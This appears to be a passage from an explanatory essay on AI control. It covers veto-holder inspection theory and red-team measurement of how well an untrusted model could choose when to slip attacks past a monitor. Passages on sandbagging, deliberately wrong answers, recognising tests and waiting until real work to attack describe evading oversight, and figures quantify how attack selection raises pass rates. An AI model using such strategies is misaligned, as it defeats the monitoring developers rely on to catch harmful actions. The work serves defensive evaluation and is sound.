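Verification may take more effort than the work is worth. Hajiaghayi, Krysta and colleagues (2025), in *Delegation with Costly Inspection*, examine how well a veto-holder can do when the proposer may lie about an option's value and each inspection has a cost. The proposer sees every option's value, while the veto-holder knows only how likely each value is and announces in advance how it will respond to each report.

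They first prove that no rule can guarantee any fixed share of the ideal result, in which the veto-holder knows the best option at no cost. Suppose there are 100 options, each with a 1% chance of being worth 100 and otherwise worth nothing. The best one is worth 63.4 on average. If a single inspection costs 62.8, a veto-holder that inspects anything keeps at most about 0.6 on average. One that inspects nothing gets 1 on average, because it cannot rely on what the proposer reports. Either way, it gets less than 2% of the ideal, and with more options the share can be as small as one likes.

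The fairer comparison is with the best rule that is possible when inspections cost money. Two simple approaches can each fall far short of it:

- **Inspecting without the proposer's help.** Let each of 100 options have a 1% chance of being worth 1, and let an inspection cost 0.02. An inspection costs twice what it finds on average, so the veto-holder does best to pick an option blindly and gets 0.01. If it asks the proposer for a good option and inspects only that one, it gets at least 0.61.
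- **Always inspecting what the proposer submits.** Let each option be worth 1 half the time, and let an inspection cost 1. The inspection uses up everything the option could be worth, while accepting one unchecked yields 0.5.

When asking the proposer is free, the veto-holder can avoid both failures by choosing the better of two policies. One is to take the option with the highest average value without inspecting it. The other is to ask for a proposal, inspect it, and accept it if its value minus the inspection cost is above a threshold. The better policy gets at least a third of the value that the best possible rule would get, or at least half if the inspection cost is the same for every option.

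In the proof, let *a* be the highest average value of any option, and let *b* be the average value of the best option after subtracting the cost of inspecting it, counting negative results as 0. Hajiaghayi and colleagues show that no rule can guarantee more than *a* + *b*. Taking an option unchecked yields *a*, and the threshold yields at least *b*/2 by the same prophet inequality that guarantees half when values are visible. If *a* is at least *b*/2, then *a* + *b* is at most 3*a*. If *a* is smaller, then *a* + *b* is less than three times *b*/2. The better of the two policies therefore always gets at least a third of what any rule can guarantee.

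The guarantee weakens if consulting the proposer also has a cost, falling from a third to a quarter when that cost is a quarter of *b*. Hajiaghayi and colleagues also give a guarantee for very high consulting costs, but the problem remains unsolved for costs in between.

If inspecting options is impractical, the veto-holder can allow or ban them by type without looking at their values, much like a read-only limit on an agent. Hajiaghayi and Shin report that such rules cannot guarantee a fixed share of the ideal result either, but that a practical method achieves at least a third of what the best such rule would.

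These results do not settle how many proposals a developer should check at random. Hajiaghayi and colleagues consider only rules that fix in advance whether each report leads to an inspection, and leave random inspection as an open problem. In their model, the only penalty for lying is losing the project, so inspections catch bad options but do not further punish the proposer for submitting them.

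They also assume that no option is worth less than 0, which makes accepting one unchecked fairly safe. Accepting an untrusted model's proposal unchecked may not be. If honest proposals are worth 10 each and one proposal in 100 is an attack worth −5,000, the average unchecked proposal is worth about −40. A developer should therefore skip inspection only when the work comes from a trusted source or the action's permissions limit the damage it could do.

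## What can tests with AI models show about the proposer's advantage?

A developer can estimate the proposer's advantage before deployment by having a red team play the part of the untrusted model and look for weaknesses. The red team can be people or an AI model told to attack. The meaning of the result depends on who chooses when to attack and how closely the red team resembles a real adversary.

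### Attacking every time and choosing when to attack

The monitor from the earlier example misses 3% of attacks on 980 ordinary occasions and 80% on 20 weak ones. If the red team attacks on all 1,000 occasions, about 45 attacks pass, so the developer measures an average pass rate of 4.5%. If the red team instead picks 40 occasions, behaves well on the rest, and gets 13 attacks through, the pass rate is 32.5%. The difference of 28 percentage points is an estimate of what the red team gained by choosing when to attack.

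The developer needs both the pass rate on chosen occasions and the average pass rate. A high rate on chosen occasions might only mean that the monitor is weak everywhere, and the average does not show how well anyone can choose.

The attacks must also be equally good in both tests. A red team that writes 1,000 attacks may put less work into each than one that writes 40, and the difference between the test results would partly reflect how well the attacks are disguised. To avoid this, the red team can write an attack for each of the 1,000 occasions and, before seeing any results, mark the 40 it would use. The testers then run all 1,000 and compare the marked attacks with the rest.

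With a sample of only 40 attacks, 13 of which passed, the true pass rate on occasions chosen this way could be anywhere from about 20% to 48%, so the gain could be anywhere from 15 to 44 points.

Testers can also find weak occasions themselves by repeating the test. The first attack passes on about 45 occasions, of which about 16 are weak and the other 29 are ordinary occasions where the monitor happened to miss the attack. A second attack on those 45 passes about 30% of the time. A third attack on the 14 occasions where both earlier attacks passed gets through 75% of the time, close to the true pass rate for weak occasions. If the monitor always gives the same action the same score, the testers need to write a new attack for each round.

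### Three hundred tests without a pass

Suppose testers attack on 300 occasions drawn at random and the monitor catches every attack. If the true average pass rate were *p*, the chance of this result would be (1 − *p*)³⁰⁰. At *p* = 1%, that chance is about 5%, so the testers can be 95% confident that the average pass rate is below about 1%. As a rule of thumb, this upper limit is 3 divided by the number of tests.

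But if 0.5% of occasions are weak, the chance that none of the 300 tests fell on a weak one is:

0.995³⁰⁰ ≈ 22%

The monitor might also catch an attack on a weak occasion by luck. If 80% of attacks pass on weak occasions and none pass on other occasions, there is a 30% chance that no attack passes in 300 tests. The testers' claim would be true, because the average pass rate would be 0.4%, but a proposer that could recognise the weak occasions would still get 80% of its attacks through.

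Rarer weak occasions are much harder to find by random testing:

| Share of occasions that are weak | Chance that 300 tests miss them all | 1,000 tests | 3,000 tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 22% | 0.7% | Almost 0% |
| 0.1% | 74% | 37% | 5% |
| 0.01% | 97% | 90% | 74% |

An agent that handles ten million occasions would still meet 1,000 weak ones if their share were 0.01%.

The 300 tests limit the pass rate of a proposer that attacks often. If the average pass rate is at most 1%, a proposer that attacks on a tenth of occasions has a pass rate of at most 10%, however well it chooses. For a proposer that attacks on 1% of occasions or fewer, the tests set no limit.

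Testers can do better than random sampling if they have a good idea of where the monitor is weak. Suppose they suspect database migrations, which make up 5% of the work, and all the weak occasions are migrations. If one migration in ten is a weak occasion, 30 tests on migrations have a 96% chance of including at least one, compared with 14% for 30 random tests. Tests on migrations show nothing about the rest of the work, so testers should still run some tests at random in case their suspicion is wrong.

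All these figures rest on the assumption that the test occasions resemble those in deployment. Bengio and colleagues describe an "evaluation gap" between results before release and behaviour in real use, and note that the variety of uses makes it very hard to design tests for every possible failure. The test sample cannot include kinds of task that first appear after release.

### Why a measured advantage can be too low

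Casper and Mindermann write that the worst behaviour testers find is only a lower limit on the worst that a model could do. They cite OpenAI's tests in April 2025, which reportedly missed that a version of GPT-4o was so agreeable that it affirmed some users' unhealthy behaviour. Bengio and colleagues likewise warn that a red team's failure to find a risk does not mean that the risk is low. The results depend on who is in the team, what instructions they have, how many rounds of attack they try, and whether the model has access to tools.

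Tests underestimate the proposer's advantage if the red team is worse at choosing when to attack than a real adversary would be. This could easily happen when testers use today's model in place of next year's. The measured advantage is then a lower bound on the stronger model's advantage, as long as the monitor and the tasks stay the same.

The stand-in may also be less willing to attack, because developers train models to refuse harmful requests. A model that plays the attacker reluctantly may choose attacks carelessly. If a model could reach the 31.9% pass rate of the moderately skilled proposer in the earlier example but chose at random half the time, its measured pass rate would be about 18%.

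A model might also underperform on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. Bengio and colleagues report experiments in which models scored lower than usual on capability tests after learning that high scores would lead to restrictions on their deployment. A model that wanted to attack later would have a similar reason to choose badly in a red-team test. Testers cannot tell sandbagging from a lack of skill by the pass rate alone.

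Casper and Mindermann describe several ways to reduce this bias. Testers can use a version of the model without the safeguards that make it refuse, give it access to tools, or make small changes to its internals. They add that established methods still cannot give high confidence about a model's worst case.

### Why it can also be too high

Testers may give the red team knowledge that a deployed model would lack, such as the threshold, the monitor's past scores, or a copy of the monitor to practise on. In the earlier example, a proposer that knows which 20 occasions are weak has a pass rate of 80%. If it knows only that these 20 are somewhere in a batch of 100, its pass rate is at most 18.4%. A test that supplied the exact list would therefore overstate the advantage of a model that could identify only the batch.

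Testers can also overstate the advantage by trying many strategies and reporting the best. Suppose they try 20 ways of choosing 40 occasions, and all 20 are no better than chance. Each has an expected pass rate of 4.5%, but the best of the 20 will have an observed pass rate of about 11.5% on average. This is the optimizer's curse again. Testers can avoid it by running the best strategy on new occasions.

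If the red team is less skilled than a real adversary but better informed, its lack of skill makes the test understate the risk and its extra information makes the test overstate it. Testers cannot tell which error is larger. They can learn more by first giving the red team all the information it could use, then repeating the test with one piece removed at a time. For example, if the pass rate drops sharply when the red team no longer sees past scores, the developer has a strong reason to keep those scores from the deployed model.

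### Can models predict their own success?

A proposer that selects its attacks has to predict which ones will pass. Most public research is on the related question of whether models can predict their success at ordinary tasks. Researchers measure *discrimination*, which is how well a model's estimates separate the tasks it will solve from those it will fail, and *calibration*, which is how closely the estimates match its actual success rates. A well-calibrated model succeeds on about 80% of the tasks to which it gives an 80% chance.

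In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025) asked models from the Llama, GPT and Claude families to estimate their chance of solving each of 1,140 Python programming tasks before they tried. All of the models were overconfident, but most were better than chance at distinguishing the tasks they would solve from those they would fail. Newer and larger models were generally no better at this, although the Claude models showed a trend of improvement.

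In a second experiment, the models decided whether to accept contracts to write programs. Each model saw 512 sequences of nine contracts, earning $1 for a correct program and losing $1 for an incorrect one. The researchers chose the tasks so that a model could solve half of them. A model that accepted every contract would therefore earn nothing on average, while one that accepted only those it could solve would earn an average of 50 cents per contract offered. The models learned whether they had succeeded after each contract they accepted.

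GPT 4.1 hardly changed its behaviour and earned about nothing. Claude Sonnet 3.5 became more selective and was accepting about half of the offers by the fifth contract. Its profits rose even though it got no better at telling which contracts it could complete. It had become only somewhat less overconfident, but because it was risk-averse, this made it decline many more contracts. Barkan and colleagues also found that the models' decisions were roughly rational given their own estimates, so their losses came mainly from overconfidence.

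This experiment resembles attack selection because a model decides when to act and is penalized for failure. But an attacker may get much less practice. If the developer shuts an agent down the first time it is caught attacking, that agent cannot learn from the failure.

In the third experiment, which used longer tasks, ten models tried to fix real software problems from a set of 499. They could use tools up to 70 times per problem and gave a new estimate of their chance of success after each use. The Claude Sonnet models became more overconfident as they worked, although the researchers had expected the estimates to improve. Only four of the ten models were significantly better at separating successes from failures after submitting their work than after the first step. Models trained to reason at length did no better than the others. If the same holds for attacks, a model may be bad at noticing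 when to abandon a plan that takes many steps.

In the first two experiments, models were not allowed to reason before giving an estimate, because they could otherwise have solved the task in their hidden reasoning. The models also date from 2025 or earlier, and Barkan and colleagues warn that calibration could improve rapidly.

### What changes the accuracy of self-prediction

A model's estimate of its own success can depend on how researchers ask for it. *Beyond Confidence* (2026) compares 12 models' self-assessments with their accuracy. When the models rated their confidence on its standard tasks, 11 overestimated their success by 10 to 41 percentage points, and Claude underestimated its success by 2.5 points. When they instead judged how much effort the tasks would take, the average estimate was closer to actual accuracy for ten of the 12. Asking only about confidence may therefore understate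 how well a model could judge its chances.

Models also seem to be better at comparing individual cases than at judging their skill in general. *Predicting Language Models' Success at Zero-Shot Probabilistic Prediction* (2025) finds that a model's rating of its own skill at a type of task is a comparatively unreliable guide to its performance. Its estimates for individual cases are usually badly calibrated too, but in many tasks they still help to decide which cases it should skip, because the model is more accurate when its estimate is more extreme. A proposer could likewise have a poor idea of its overall pass rate but some ability to pick the better occasions.

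Training can improve an agent's ability to predict its own failures. *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (2026) describes rewarding an agent for confidence estimates that match its eventual results. The agent learned to tell earlier which tasks it would fail, but not which attempts at the same task would fail. Attack selection mainly requires telling tasks apart, since the proposer chooses between occasions. However, the clearest results come from a small model in two text-based environments, and a test in a third was inconclusive.

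### How much skill a proposer would need

Discrimination scores can give a rough idea of the proposer's gain. Suppose again that 2% of occasions are weak, and that the proposer gives each occasion a rating. Its skill is the chance that it rates a randomly chosen weak occasion above a randomly chosen ordinary one. If its ratings for the two groups follow bell curves of equal width, the pass rates are:

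| Proposer's skill | Pass rate if it attacks on 4% of occasions | Pass rate if it attacks on 0.1% |
|---|---|---|
| 50% (guessing) | 4.5% | 4.5% |
| 70% | 9% | 16% |
| 80% | 13% | 34% |
| 90% | 21% | 66% |
| 100% | 41.5% | 80% |

Even a skill of 70% doubles the pass rate of a proposer that attacks on 4% of occasions and more than triples that of one that attacks on 0.1%. But skill scores from the self-prediction studies don't apply to this table, because they measure how well a model predicts its own errors, while a proposer has to predict the monitor's errors.

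Overconfidence does not affect the table, because adding 20 points to every estimate leaves the ranking unchanged. It matters when the model decides whether to attack at all, because an overconfident model is harder to deter and also easier to catch. If getting caught is 9 times as bad for the model as succeeding is good, an attack is worthwhile only when its chance of passing is above 90%. A well-calibrated model would then never attack in the example, where the chance is only 80% even on the weak occasions. A model that believed the chance was 95% would attack, and the monitor would catch it one time in five.

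### Can models tell a test from deployment?

A model that can recognise a test can behave well during it and wait until real work to misbehave. Bengio and colleagues report that models now regularly identify evaluation prompts as tests, and distinguish tests from deployment more often than before. Dangerous capabilities could therefore go undetected before release. They give examples in which OpenAI's o3 model wrote in its reasoning, during some tests, that the task might be a test. Research on what causes this ability, and on whether developers can prevent it, is at an early stage.

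Casper and Mindermann, writing five months later, say that models' ability to recognise tests has already undermined some evaluations. After testing Claude 4.6, the evaluation group Apollo Research concluded that its results were not reliable evidence that the model was aligned, because the model so often mentioned that it might be in a test. It is unclear how reliably future models will recognise well-designed tests.

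The most detailed measurements come from Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026), in *EvalDetectBench*. They showed 12 models 746 records of AI conversations and coding sessions, 413 from tests and 333 from real use, and asked which came from tests. For a randomly chosen pair of one test record and one real record, the chance that a model rated the test record as more test-like ranged from 76% to 89%, depending on the model. Claude Opus 4.6 scored highest. Among the models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, the newest in each family did best.

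Part of this score may reflect writing style. When Li and colleagues had models judge records of real use, all the judges tended to rate text by Claude models as more realistic than text by GPT or Gemini models. Which model wrote a record explained about 11% of the variation in ratings. Li and colleagues partly corrected for this when they had suitable data. The records of real use also came from public collections, which probably differ from any one company's traffic.

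Li and colleagues treat their scores as an upper limit, since a model that cannot recognise a test when asked is unlikely to notice one unprompted. This holds only if the models answer honestly, which the study did not check. A model could hide the ability by deliberately giving wrong answers.

Evidence from inside the models avoids this problem because it does not depend on their answers. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) trained simple classifiers on the internal activity of six models to separate test prompts from deployment prompts. The best classifier for each model scored above 70% on the same kind of scale. *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models* (2025) had already found such internal differences, although nobody had explicitly trained the models to distinguish the two kinds of prompt. These results show that the models contain this information,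 but not that they use it to decide how to behave.

A model that scores 89% still makes many errors, but one that attacks rarely can wait until it is confident the work is real. Suppose it sets a threshold strict enough that it mistakes only 1% of tests for real work. Under the same bell-curve assumption as before, it would still recognise about 28% of real occasions, or about 9% if its score were 76%. An agent with thousands of tasks would have many chances to attack, while 300 hidden tests would trigger only about three attacks.

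A model's ability to recognise tests matters less when testers openly tell it to attack, because it already knows it is being tested. Such a test measures how well the model can choose its attacks, provided it makes an honest effort. To learn whether a model would attack without instructions, testers have to give it an opportunity that it believes is real. The absence of attacks in hidden tests is therefore not strong evidence of good behaviour unless the developer also knows how well the model recognises such tests.

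### How large is the advantage in practice?

Attack selection depends more on ranking occasions by how likely the monitor is to miss an attack than on any other ability described above. The proposer can choose well without good calibration, which is useful to it only if getting caught has serious consequences. Recognising tests helps a model reach deployment with a clean record, but it isn't necessary for choosing between real occasions.

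The public evidence does not show how large the advantage is. Studies of self-prediction show that models can often rank their own chances of success better than guessing, and studies of test recognition show that they can sort some situations by small clues in the text. Neither kind of study measures how well a model predicts another model's mistakes. That could even be easier if the monitor has obvious weaknesses, such as trouble with long programs.

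Barkan and colleagues propose a more direct experiment but leave it for future work. Researchers would ask models to estimate their chances of getting harmful code past a monitor, then have them try and compare the estimates with the results. To find the proposer's gain, researchers would also need to let the models skip occasions and measure the pass rate on the skipped ones.

Even a precise answer would apply only to the model, monitor and tasks tested, so developers need to repeat the measurement whenever they replace the model or the monitor, or give the agent a new kind of work.
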